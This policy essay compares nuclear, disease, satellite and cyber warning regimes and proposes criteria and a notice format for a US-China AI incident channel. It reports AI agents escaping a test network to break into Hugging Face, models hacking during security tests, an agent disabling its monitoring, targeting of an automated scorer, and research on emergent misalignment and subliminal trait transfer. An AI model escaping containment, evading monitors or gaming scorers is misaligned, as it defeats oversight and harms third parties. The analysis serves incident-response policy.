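Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It requires a country that has a nuclear accident to notify the states that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notice should cover the cause of the release and its likely path, so that those states can protect people. Each country also names a contact point available at all hours.

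The convention imposes no duty to report an accident unless a significant release is likely to cross a border. If a reactor operator prevents a meltdown with minutes to spare and no such release is likely, the convention doesn't require a report, even though the operator may have learned something vital for every similar reactor.

It can also fail when a release does cross borders. In the autumn of 2017, stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, but no government reported an accident. Scientists used weather data to trace the release to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear complex is located. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The levels over most of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if Mayak was the source. Other countries could detect the release with their own monitors,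 but they could not make anyone explain it.

Operators from both Cold War blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant belongs to it. Members send each other confidential reports about events, including ones that released no radiation, and their engineers inspect each other's plants. An operator can therefore tell others who run the same kind of reactor about a mistake without telling the press.

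A report helps only if somebody acts on it. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The industry knew the case well, yet when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, its owner, a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), still had vital electrical equipment where the water could reach it. WANO later expanded its inspections to cover more of a plant's design and its preparations for severe accidents.

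No organization like WANO connects AI developers across the two blocs. The closest equivalent, the Frontier Model Forum, has no Chinese members. Nuclear operators also have a commercial reason to help each other that AI companies largely lack. A power company in Ohio does not compete with one in Guangdong for customers, and an accident at either can turn the public against both.

### A listed disease and an unlisted one

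Under the International Health Regulations, governments must always notify the WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For any other event, officials answer four questions: whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

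China's record suggests that it helps to list the diseases that countries must always report to the WHO. The list includes any flu subtype new to humans. In March 2013, Chinese laboratories confirmed that three people had caught H7N9, a bird flu never before found in humans. China notified the WHO two days later and shared the virus's genetic sequence.

The virus that caused COVID-19 was new, so it was not on any list, although a serious and unusual pneumonia would have met two of the criteria. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by Wuhan's health commission and from other open sources. It asked China for verification the next day. The regulations allow 24 hours for a first reply, but China answered on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but no sequence was made public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one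 without waiting for official permission. China did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

The two outbreaks differed in other ways, and a list would not have removed the political pressure on officials in Wuhan. But it is harder for officials to say they are still assessing the situation when the disease is on a list. The WHO's right to act on unofficial reports also helped, because the organisation could question Beijing without waiting to be notified. No international body has the right to act on unofficial reports of AI incidents.

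Countries that report promptly may also suffer for it. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of identifying it, and many governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Under the regulations, governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions, but they face no penalty for imposing them.

### Who should move the satellite?

The United States and China have no treaty that obliges them to exchange collision warnings in orbit. For years, NASA sent China notes when an American and a Chinese satellite might collide, asking China not to maneuver its satellite while the American one moved. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* reports that China often did not reply, according to Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability. Once, China moved its satellite despite the request. No harm followed, but satellites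 can collide if both operators move them without coordinating.

On 1 October 2025, according to *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*, China's space agency initiated contact with NASA and offered to move its own satellite if the American one held still. The evidence is a conference remark by one official, Drew, who said this had never happened before. A single notice does not establish a regular practice. The Space Review reports that observers did not know whether China's policy had changed or whether it had more to lose as its satellite fleets grew.

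An earlier dispute shows what happens when rivals lack a working channel of communication. In late 2021 China complained to the United Nations that satellites from SpaceX's Starlink network had come dangerously close to its space station. The US government replied that the approaches had posed no significant risk and that China had never contacted it about them. American law makes communication harder still. The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's dealings with China, has been in every year's spending legislation since 2011, according to the House Science Committee.

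Some companies don't even know how to reach other satellite operators. About 1,500 working satellites pass through the orbits Amazon uses, and an Amazon manager said his team had contact details for the operators of only half of them. When the team telephoned a Korean operator about a possible collision, the person who answered said they had not ordered anything from Amazon. A manager from the Chinese company GalaxySpace likewise said he didn't know whom to call about satellite operations.

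### Would a rival notice an AI failure anyway?

A collision damages both ships, radiation sets off foreign monitors, and each side can track the other's satellites. In such cases the other side is likely to find out, so a government gains little by staying silent and can at least give its own account first. The receiver can also check the notice against its own records.

Outsiders can also detect some AI incidents. An agent that breaks into a foreign server leaves traces in the server's logs, and Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI did. But the victim may not know whose agent it was, especially if it ran on rented computers in a third country. The ruthenium case suggests that clear physical evidence is of limited use if nobody admits to being the source.

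Dangerous test results and near misses inside an AI company resemble the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983, because a rival usually cannot detect them. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement covered near misses in principle, but both governments kept quiet about their worst ones. A clause requiring the United States and China to share AI near misses would probably work no better unless somebody outside the developer could see them. WANO solves this problem at nuclear plants by sending in engineers from other companies, but OpenAI and DeepSeek seem unlikely to admit each other's inspectors.

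### How much would the notice give away?

In the cases that worked, sharing information often carried little risk for the side doing it. A satellite notice mainly reveals a move that the other side would soon see anyway. The 1972 agreement left out submerged submarines, its most sensitive subject, and WANO members don't have to tell the public what they tell each other.

AI warnings vary much more in what they reveal. An AI agreement could exclude the most sensitive details, as the navies did, but then it would not cover some of the most dangerous failures.

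Sharing a report may also hurt the sender even if it reveals no secrets. South Africa lost tourists because it reported a coronavirus variant. AI developers have seen something comparable at home, where Amazon's report of a weakness in Anthropic's model led to the export order of June 2026. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably expect other countries to cite any failure it admits as a reason to ban its models.

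### Who would answer?

Naval staffs negotiated the 1972 U.S.–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Participants in the yearly reviews knew how hard it is to turn a large ship and wanted their own crews to survive. Reactor and satellite operators have similar shared knowledge and interests.

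AI engineers in San Francisco and Beijing do much the same work, so each side has suitable counterparts. But they work for competing companies, and the officials who negotiated the incident channel deal mainly with trade and finance. A list of technical contacts, including someone on each side who speaks the other's language, would cost almost nothing and could prevent an exchange like Amazon's with the Korean operator.

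Good relationships between professionals are not enough if their superiors control what they may say. The heads of the American and Chinese disease control centres knew each other and spoke in the first days of January 2020, but this did not speed up the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence. The Soviet naval officers who met the Americans every year could speak much more freely, because the Incidents at Sea Agreement had already authorised them to discuss collisions.

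An agreement can also specify what a side must do when it receives a report. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement on dangerous military activities, modeled on their incidents-at-sea agreement. Under the terms that Raynova quotes, a side that detects harmful interference with its command networks may tell the other. If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must quickly stop them. Neither side has to prove hostile intent first. The same rule would suit an AI agent loose in a foreign network, if the government receiving the complaint could quickly find out which company was running the agent.

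## What could a withheld warning cost?

The harm done by withholding a warning is the harm the warning would have prevented. This is usually less than the harm of the whole disaster, because the receiver might have ignored the warning. Four disasters outside AI give some idea of how large that part is. In each, somebody knew of the danger beforehand, but the people who needed the information got it late, in part or not at all. The two nuclear disasters each happened inside one country, so rivalry between blocs was not why the information failed to reach people in those cases.

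### Two reactor accidents with known precursors

On the night of 29–30 November 1975, an operator at the Leningrad nuclear power plant disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs what followed, mostly from memoirs. The crew wanted to produce electricity again quickly, but xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up and suppressing the reaction, so they pulled out nearly all the control rods. One small region of the core returned to power while xenon still suppressed the rest, and that region overheated until a fuel channel burst.

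The ministry that made nuclear weapons ran the Leningrad plant, while the energy ministry ran Chernobyl, which was about to get reactors of the same type, called RBMK. After the accident at Leningrad, the weapons ministry investigated it internally and did not let the energy ministry's staff read the findings. A trainee from Chernobyl who came to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident could not see the log because the plant's director had forbidden it.

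Part of the remedy did reach Chernobyl. New rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. The plant's former deputy chief engineer wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff understood this as a way to spread power evenly. He had supervised the test that destroyed the reactor and had reason to shift the blame, but a review by the IAEA's safety advisory group supports his account on this point. The operators did not know that with too few rods in the core, boiling in the cooling water would sharply speed up the reaction.

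On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl too withdrew nearly all the control rods, and the reactor exploded. By that August the Soviet government had counted 31 deaths, 203 people still suffering from acute radiation sickness and 135,000 evacuated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*.

A frank account of the Leningrad accident would probably have made Chernobyl's operators more careful, but it might not have prevented the disaster. The emergency shutdown probably made the surge worse, because rods entering from the fully withdrawn position could at first speed up the reaction. Engineers had discovered this fault at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and announced restrictions, but nobody imposed them.

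The American case is better evidence for the value of a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the reactor lost cooling water. Misleading readings led the operators to think the system was full, so they cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. A senior engineer at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wrote that his warning "fell between the cracks".

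Thirteen months after that warning, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the operators made the same mistake. Part of the core melted. The Black Vault's *Possible Determination of an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence at Three Mile Island* notes that the plant released little radioactivity. The clean-up still took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion. The commission concluded that heeding the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident.

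Babcock & Wilcox knew of nine earlier cases in which these valves had stuck open but had not told its customers. Even with a warning, the owner of Three Mile Island might not have acted, because it was poorly prepared to use such news. Analysts without nuclear training sorted the reports from other plants, and a report could take months to reach the right person. The training department gave one two-hour class a year on what had gone wrong elsewhere. The valve had also stuck open at Three Mile Island a year before the accident. The owner responded by installing a light that showed whether the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed.

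### A secret report and a secret flaw

In January 2003 Chinese health experts investigated a strange pneumonia in Guangdong, the province next to Hong Kong. Their report, marked "top secret", reached the provincial health bureau on 27 January, but for three days no official authorized to open it was available, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). The label also stopped Guangdong's officials from discussing the outbreak with other provinces or with Hong Kong, which has its own health system. Hong Kong's health department tried to contact them on 10 February and got no response. Eleven days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel. The disease, later named SARS, killed 299 people in the city and 349 in mainland China.

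The SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong* judged that the city's epidemic "might have been ameliorated" with accurate information. That cautious wording seems right, because the secret report didn't mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. Sharing it unchanged would have helped only a little. Hong Kong's hospitals were also looking for severe pneumonia, while the patient who started the outbreak at the Prince of Wales Hospital had a much milder illness.

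The most useful warning would have been that SARS was infecting hospital staff, who made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases by the end of February. The World Health Organization's first global alert, on 12 March, helped doctors elsewhere find and isolate suspected cases earlier, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2003).

The fourth case, the Windows flaw that the NSA withheld, did cross bloc lines. The agency warned Microsoft after more than five years, but only because someone had stolen its attack tool, EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post story. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April (International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*).

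On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and that patients in England lost an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack also hit Russia's interior ministry.

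When WannaCry struck, users had had about two months to install the patch. England's health service had sent out critical alerts in March and April, yet every health organisation that WannaCry infected was still running unpatched or unsupported Windows. The Conversation argued that if the NSA had disclosed the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update. Many old computers would also have been replaced by then with ones that had the patch, so earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of the damage, though not all of it.

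The NSA's defenders point to the benefits of withholding the warning. One former employee called the intelligence from EternalBlue "unreal", and Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to such arguments by saying that tools in government hands have repeatedly leaked and caused widespread damage (Fortune, 2017).

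### Would an AI failure in one bloc recur in the other?

The people who did not receive these warnings were running the same type of reactor or the same software as those who had the information, or were exposed to the same virus. AI developers in rival blocs have less in common, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show where their similarities matter.

Shared training methods can produce the same fault in American and Chinese models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An open model from Alibaba did the same, though less often. A Chinese developer could therefore have learned something about its own models from a warning about GPT-4o.

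A warning about a method is useful only to developers that use it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models gradually became less safe when they repeatedly learned from themselves as the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the same starting models on answers from the initial teacher, the problem did not appear. They also found that standard tests of general ability may not reveal the problem, so a developer using the procedure might not discover it without being told.

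Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, the figure would be 33%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings and warns that the number of companies behind a group of models is a poor measure of how independent the models are. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that models could share failures because developers use much of the same training data and may train models on text that other models wrote.

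More capable models resemble each other more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. Failures may therefore carry over between American and Chinese models more often as the Chinese models catch up. But this evidence comes from exam questions and simulated trades, and nobody appears to have measured how often two countries' agents escape from a test in the same way.

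A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up hidden traits from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models, the partly trained versions from which developers build finished ones. If a Chinese company trained its own base model on Claude's answers, the resulting model would therefore probably not inherit faults that leave no visible sign in the text, though it could still copy visible bad habits.

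Open weights remove some of this protection. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested a method in which the student model writes its own answers and the teacher only rates how likely it would have been to write each word fragment. Harmful tendencies still passed to the student, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's text. A developer can easily get such ratings from a model it has downloaded, but usually not from a rival's closed one. It can also build its product on the downloaded model, starting with every fault the original developer left in. American companies that build on Chinese open models would therefore need warnings from China.

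Common software is the surest route, because both sides have the same flaw. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their test network through another company's product, and any laboratory using that product was exposed too. AI may add more of these shared flaws. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), groups of models wrote and reviewed code over several rounds. The groups reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but certain kinds became more common, often the same ones whichever model the group used. One lets an attacker insert false entries into a program's log, which would make a later incident harder to investigate.

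Other failures will stay local. A Chinese lab is unlikely to have the broken practice form that led Anthropic's model to submit real visa applications, though its agents may well look for a live system to use instead when a practice system fails.

### How long does a warning stay useful?

If a failure appears only when models reach a certain level of ability, developers in the leading country will encounter it first, and their rivals will encounter it when they reach the same level. A warning sent in between can reach the rivals before they encounter the failure themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about 4 months behind closed ones, and in July the UK AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese open models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The table subtracts the disclosure delay from that gap.

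| Delay before disclosure | Time left with a 4-month gap | Time left with a 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | None; the warning is 2 months late | 1 month |

These figures hold only if the gap stays constant, the sender's model fails as soon as it reaches the dangerous level, the rival's model fails at the same level, and the rival reads the warning on the day of disclosure. They also come from comparing open and closed models, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China and the United States, although most of the leading open models are Chinese. Laboratories also have unreleased models, so a Chinese laboratory could reach the dangerous level in private and have less time than the table shows, while an American developer could find the fault well before release and give more time.

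The receiver needs some of the remaining time to act. If the gap is four months and rebuilding a test network takes one month, a three-month delay leaves no time to spare. OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal would have used up about 70% of a four-month gap.

A late warning can still prevent harm, because a failure rarely happens as soon as it becomes possible. If a Chinese model had a 10% chance of failing each month after reaching the dangerous level, the chance of a failure would be 72% within a year but only 19% within the first two months. A warning that arrived two months late and removed the fault would still prevent nearly three-quarters of the failures expected in that year.

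The calculation does not apply to failures that have little to do with how capable a model is. A flaw in software that both countries use threatens both from the start, so each day of delay prolongs the risk. A warning about a training method stays useful until the rival starts its next training run. A Chinese developer that is months behind can rarely be the first to encounter a failure caused by greater capability, so its warnings would be most useful when they concern methods, software or the Chinese open models that Americans use.

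### When an accident looks like an attack

A warning that arrives months later is too late for a government that must decide within a week whether somebody has attacked it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An AI agent running on rented servers in a third country could leave an equally misleading trail.

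Investigators can also identify the tool correctly and still blame the wrong user. After WannaCry, Vladimir Putin said that the virus had originated with American intelligence agencies. He was right about EternalBlue, the exploit it used, but the American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. Chinese investigators might likewise recognise an American model behind an intrusion and wrongly conclude that Washington was responsible. Identifying a Chinese open model would help American investigators even less, because anyone can download and run one.

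The sender may not know enough to correct the mistake, as OpenAI didn't in the first days after the Hugging Face break-in. But a developer that already knows about an escape and says nothing doesn't have that excuse. The other government then has to choose between explanations without the developer's information, during the hours or days when the choice matters most.

No misread cyber intrusion is known to have started a war, and governments have tolerated many intrusions that they blamed on rivals. The chance of a violent response to any single AI accident is probably very small, but the expected cost could still be large enough to matter. If, for illustration, withholding a warning added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conflict costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $1 billion, about as much as the clean-up at Three Mile Island.

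### When disclosure helps attackers

Disclosure can cause harm too. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft published patches for four flaws in its Exchange email software, which a group it linked to the Chinese state had been exploiting. About a week later, the security company ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups using the flaws. Some of these groups had started before the patches came out, so publication didn't cause all of the attacks, but it did make the flaws easier for other attackers to find.

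Publishing a fault can be more dangerous when it is in an AI model, because some of these faults have no quick patch. If a researcher publishes a way to make an open model help with a biological weapon, the developer can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Warning only the developer would reveal less, but it would leave everyone else who runs the model unprepared.

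The harm from disclosure depends largely on which details get out. A skilled attacker would have needed time to turn a bare description of the Windows flaw into a working attack, but the Shadow Brokers published working code that a novice could use, and WannaCry followed about a month later. Potential victims knew too little about how urgent the threat was. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told The Washington Post that the NSA had been right to alert Microsoft but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. English hospitals received 39 security alerts between March and May 2017, and those about the Windows flaw were easy to overlook.

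## What should trigger a warning, and what should it say?

If governments used an AI incident channel for everything, important warnings could get lost among the rest, as they did in 2017 when English hospitals received too many alerts. The channel would be just as useless if governments waited until they were certain of the facts. They need a rule for choosing which events to report, and a short notice stating what the receiver should look for.

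### Eight questions

The most detailed public rule comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight questions. The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means asking other countries to help respond, "alert" means sending information or offering support, and "discard" means taking no international action.

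| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI system help cause the event? | Continue | Discard |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Does the event meet one of three conditions for immediate escalation? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events? | Assess them together | Assess it alone |
| 5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale? | Escalate | Continue |
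| 6. Does stopping its spread across borders, or responding to it, require international coordination? | Escalate | Continue |
| 7. Will permanent harm have consequences abroad that need coordination? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Has a near miss or hazard exposed a danger that nobody has adequately dealt with? | Alert | Discard |

The three conditions in question 3 are that a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; that somebody has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained; and that a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. None of them requires proof of harm. They work like the list of diseases that governments must always report to the World Health Organization.

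Question 6 covers failures that spread. A fault in a popular model can pass into every product built on it, a thief can copy a dangerous capability, or many AI systems can make a problem worse by reacting to each other. If the problem is spreading faster than one country can contain it, that country needs help even if it has done little harm so far.

For question 7, assessors consider in turn whether anyone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the damage to society. They score each stage from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). Early on, they use the worst score that fits the evidence, because a government that dismisses an incident too soon may lose the chance to respond. If nobody can regain control, the later stages automatically get a 1.

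### What happened in the test

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real or alleged incidents:

- They escalated five: the use of Claude for espionage by the group GTG-1002; the mass production of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian-funded campaign of AI-written fake news; and a network of more than 280 websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data.
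- They gave two an alert. In one, researchers needed less than three minutes to get about 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- They discarded three: an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

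The ricin case was a near miss involving a potential weapon of mass destruction, but nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and they already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case seems inconsistent with the framework's first question, under which assessors should keep a case open provisionally while they find out more if the evidence about AI's role is weak or disputed. If India had asked the developers whose chatbots the suspects might have used, their answers could have settled whether AI was involved.

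The military case is also odd because Gomez and colleagues used it to show what excluding a field from scope would do, although they recommend no such exclusion. They acknowledge that the ten incidents they tested cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might reach different answers. The test is therefore better evidence of where the rules are unclear than of how accurately they sort incidents.

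### Why waiting for harm fails

Gomez and colleagues fault current law mainly because most reporting duties begin only after confirmed harm. If a developer sees a thief copy its model's weights, it may never hear of the injuries that follow, and the hospital treating the victims can't see the theft. The developer can avoid this problem by escalating as soon as it sees the theft.

Reporting before harm occurs will produce warnings about events that would have ended safely, but question 3 limits immediate escalation to three conditions in which the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. A needless warning about stolen weights uses some of the receiver's staff time.

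Another fault is that the law considers incidents one at a time, so it can miss a series of minor failures with the same cause. Gomez and colleagues propose adding up the harm from incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period, but this works only if someone can see all the reports.

Some legal thresholds are also too vague to apply quickly. An engineer can't easily decide whether an incident infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand.

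Even with better rules, developers would miss some cases. The Russian campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them, so an incident channel also needs contacts outside the AI industry.

### The Hugging Face break-in, date by date

The July 2026 break-in shows how the questions would work as facts emerge. The table applies them to what people knew on each date.

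| Date | New information | Questions met | Outcome | Possible notice to Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | 1, 2, 8 | Alert | Agents in separate tests can communicate through shared systems; check yours |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents bring down an internal service | 1, 2, 8; also 4, with hindsight | Alert | The same advice, with the outage as another sign to look for |
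| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | 1, 2; arguably 3 and 6 | Provisionally escalate | The dates of the attack, and a request to check whether the agent came from China |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds that the agents were its own and says they escaped through a software flaw | 6; 3 until it confirms control | Escalate | Whose agents they were, that no government sent them, and roughly how they escaped |
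| About 28 July | OpenAI names the software | 6 | Update | The product, and how to protect it |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models during security tests | 4 | Update | Two companies have had this problem; review all tests of hacking ability |
| 26 August | Investigators publish a fuller account of the agents' aims | No new ones | Correction | Protect the automated scorer as well as the answers |

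Question 3 is the hardest to apply. On 16 July nobody knew who had built the agent, so nobody could confirm that its developer was able to stop it. Under a literal reading of the question, that is enough to escalate. But the attack had ended three days earlier, so an assessor could reasonably wait for evidence that the agent was still active.

Question 6 gives a firmer reason to warn from 21 July, because other laboratories might have been running the same vulnerable software. No published evidence suggests that the harm was severe enough for question 5 or permanent enough for question 7. Beijing would have received no notice if the governments had used only questions 5 and 7.

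The late-May alert would have been the most useful because it would have come before the break-in, but Washington could have sent it only if OpenAI had told officials what it had seen.

### Which trigger should the two countries choose?

Two of the experts VOA interviewed suggested simpler triggers. Paul Triolo suggested unauthorised access by an agent, and Kyle Chan suggested serious physical or economic harm. The table compares their triggers with the eight questions.

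| Event | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Met | Probably not met | Escalate |
| An AI cyberattack accidentally closes a hospital | Met if an agent gained unauthorised access | Met | Probably escalate |
| A thief takes a dangerous model's weights, with no known harm | Not met | Not met | Escalate |
| An agent disables its monitoring in a laboratory | Not met | Not met | Alert if the danger remains |

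Triolo's trigger suits a first agreement because the victim can often detect the event too, which gives the other government a reason to report it. The drawback is that agents may test the limits of websites all the time, as agents on Tencent's systems did with Alibaba's map service. The governments could require a notice only when an agent gets past a login or another security barrier in the other country.

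Chan's trigger would produce few false alarms, but the warning would often arrive after the damage. A late warning would still help the receiver prevent a second case, and governments may find this trigger easier to accept at first.

Melanie Sisson separates research accidents from deliberate attacks. That distinction matters for the response, but it is a poor test for whether to send a notice, because the sender may not know which one it is facing. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have known on 16 July. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for this reason, and health officials likewise report a dangerous outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. The notice could list the cause as unknown, to be classified later.

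Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September that Washington had proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That criterion is vague enough that officials could apply it to almost any incident or almost none. The policy proposal *Incident reporting* is far more specific. It would give governments 48 hours to report an AI incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs over $200,000, or disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour.

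Numerical thresholds are easy to apply, but these produce odd results. At $50 an hour, 4,000 hours of repair work would cost $200,000, enough to reach the financial threshold, while the death of a single patient might not count. An agent could do a lot in 48 hours. Governments could keep the numerical thresholds for ordinary harm and require immediate notice when an agent escapes control.

### Fuller proposals from both countries

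In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a voluntary line for events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. It would cover malfunctions, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups, but not gradual problems or clearly hostile acts that a government attributes to the other state. They add that a call on the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice.

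None of the five incidents that Gomez and colleagues escalated would clearly qualify under these limits. Three involved state-backed operations, and the other two built up through many separate uses of chatbots. The two proposals could both still be sound, because Elmgren and Koh want a line that two rivals might agree to use in an emergency, while Gomez and colleagues want to identify every incident that needs international attention.

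If the line is voluntary, countries might not use it to report the worst failures. But a binding duty would take longer to negotiate and would be hard to enforce for events that only one country can see. A sensible compromise would be a voluntary agreement with a short list of events that both sides say they will always report.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Industry representatives would take part. The reviews are valuable because officials could correct early accounts, as investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of its agents' goals.

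Tsinghua University's CISS, the centre that runs the talks with Brookings, calls misuse by non-state groups the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests beginning with cyberattacks and biological threats. A warning about a criminal gang embarrasses neither government. However, warnings limited to misuse would not help with an agent that escapes by itself, so the governments could start there only if they also set a date for adding malfunctions.

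### What should the first notice contain?

OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has 29 criteria, which would help with a later report but are too many for the first hours of an emergency. The eleven fields below would fit on one page. The examples are from an imagined notice sent by Washington on 21 July about the Hugging Face case, and some of the details are invented. The ratings of how much each disclosure could harm the sender are judgements.

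| Field | Example | Disclosure cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, time and signature | State Department, 14:00 GMT | Low |
| Type and urgency | Incident; urgent | Low |
| What happened | Agents left a test network and entered an outside platform | Low, since the victim has announced it |
| Current status | The developer is shutting the agents down | High if it can't |
| Who directed it | No government ordered the intrusion | Low |
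| Kind of system | Language-model agents that can run commands | Medium |
| Signs to look for | Test machines contacting unfamiliar addresses | Medium; high if the information comes from spying |
| How people noticed | Somebody found that the victim had already revoked stolen credentials | High, because it shows what monitoring missed |
| What stops it | Blocking outgoing traffic | Low; high if the remedy reveals a training method |
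| Confidence and gaps | Ownership certain; motive unclear | Low |
| Contact | An engineer and an interpreter | Low |

The sender should leave four other high-risk items out of the first notice: the location of an unrepaired software flaw, the agents' full instructions, complete logs and test code. These risk ratings fit the general view in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that non-technical exchanges carry less risk of helping Chinese AI development.

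The notice only has to help engineers check their own systems that day, though they may complain that it has too little detail to reproduce the failure. The sender can release more once it has repaired the flaw. The field on how people noticed the failure is the hardest to decide on, because the answer is useful to the receiver but risky for the sender to disclose. The sender could give a general answer, such as "a person noticed, and automated monitoring did not".

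### False alarms and forged messages

Even a careful screening process can produce mostly false alarms if serious incidents are rare. Suppose American developers flag 200 events a year, of which four are serious threats to China. If officials pass on all four, plus 10% of the others by mistake, Beijing receives about 24 urgent notices. About 20 of those are false alarms, so its staff may soon stop reading the notices promptly.

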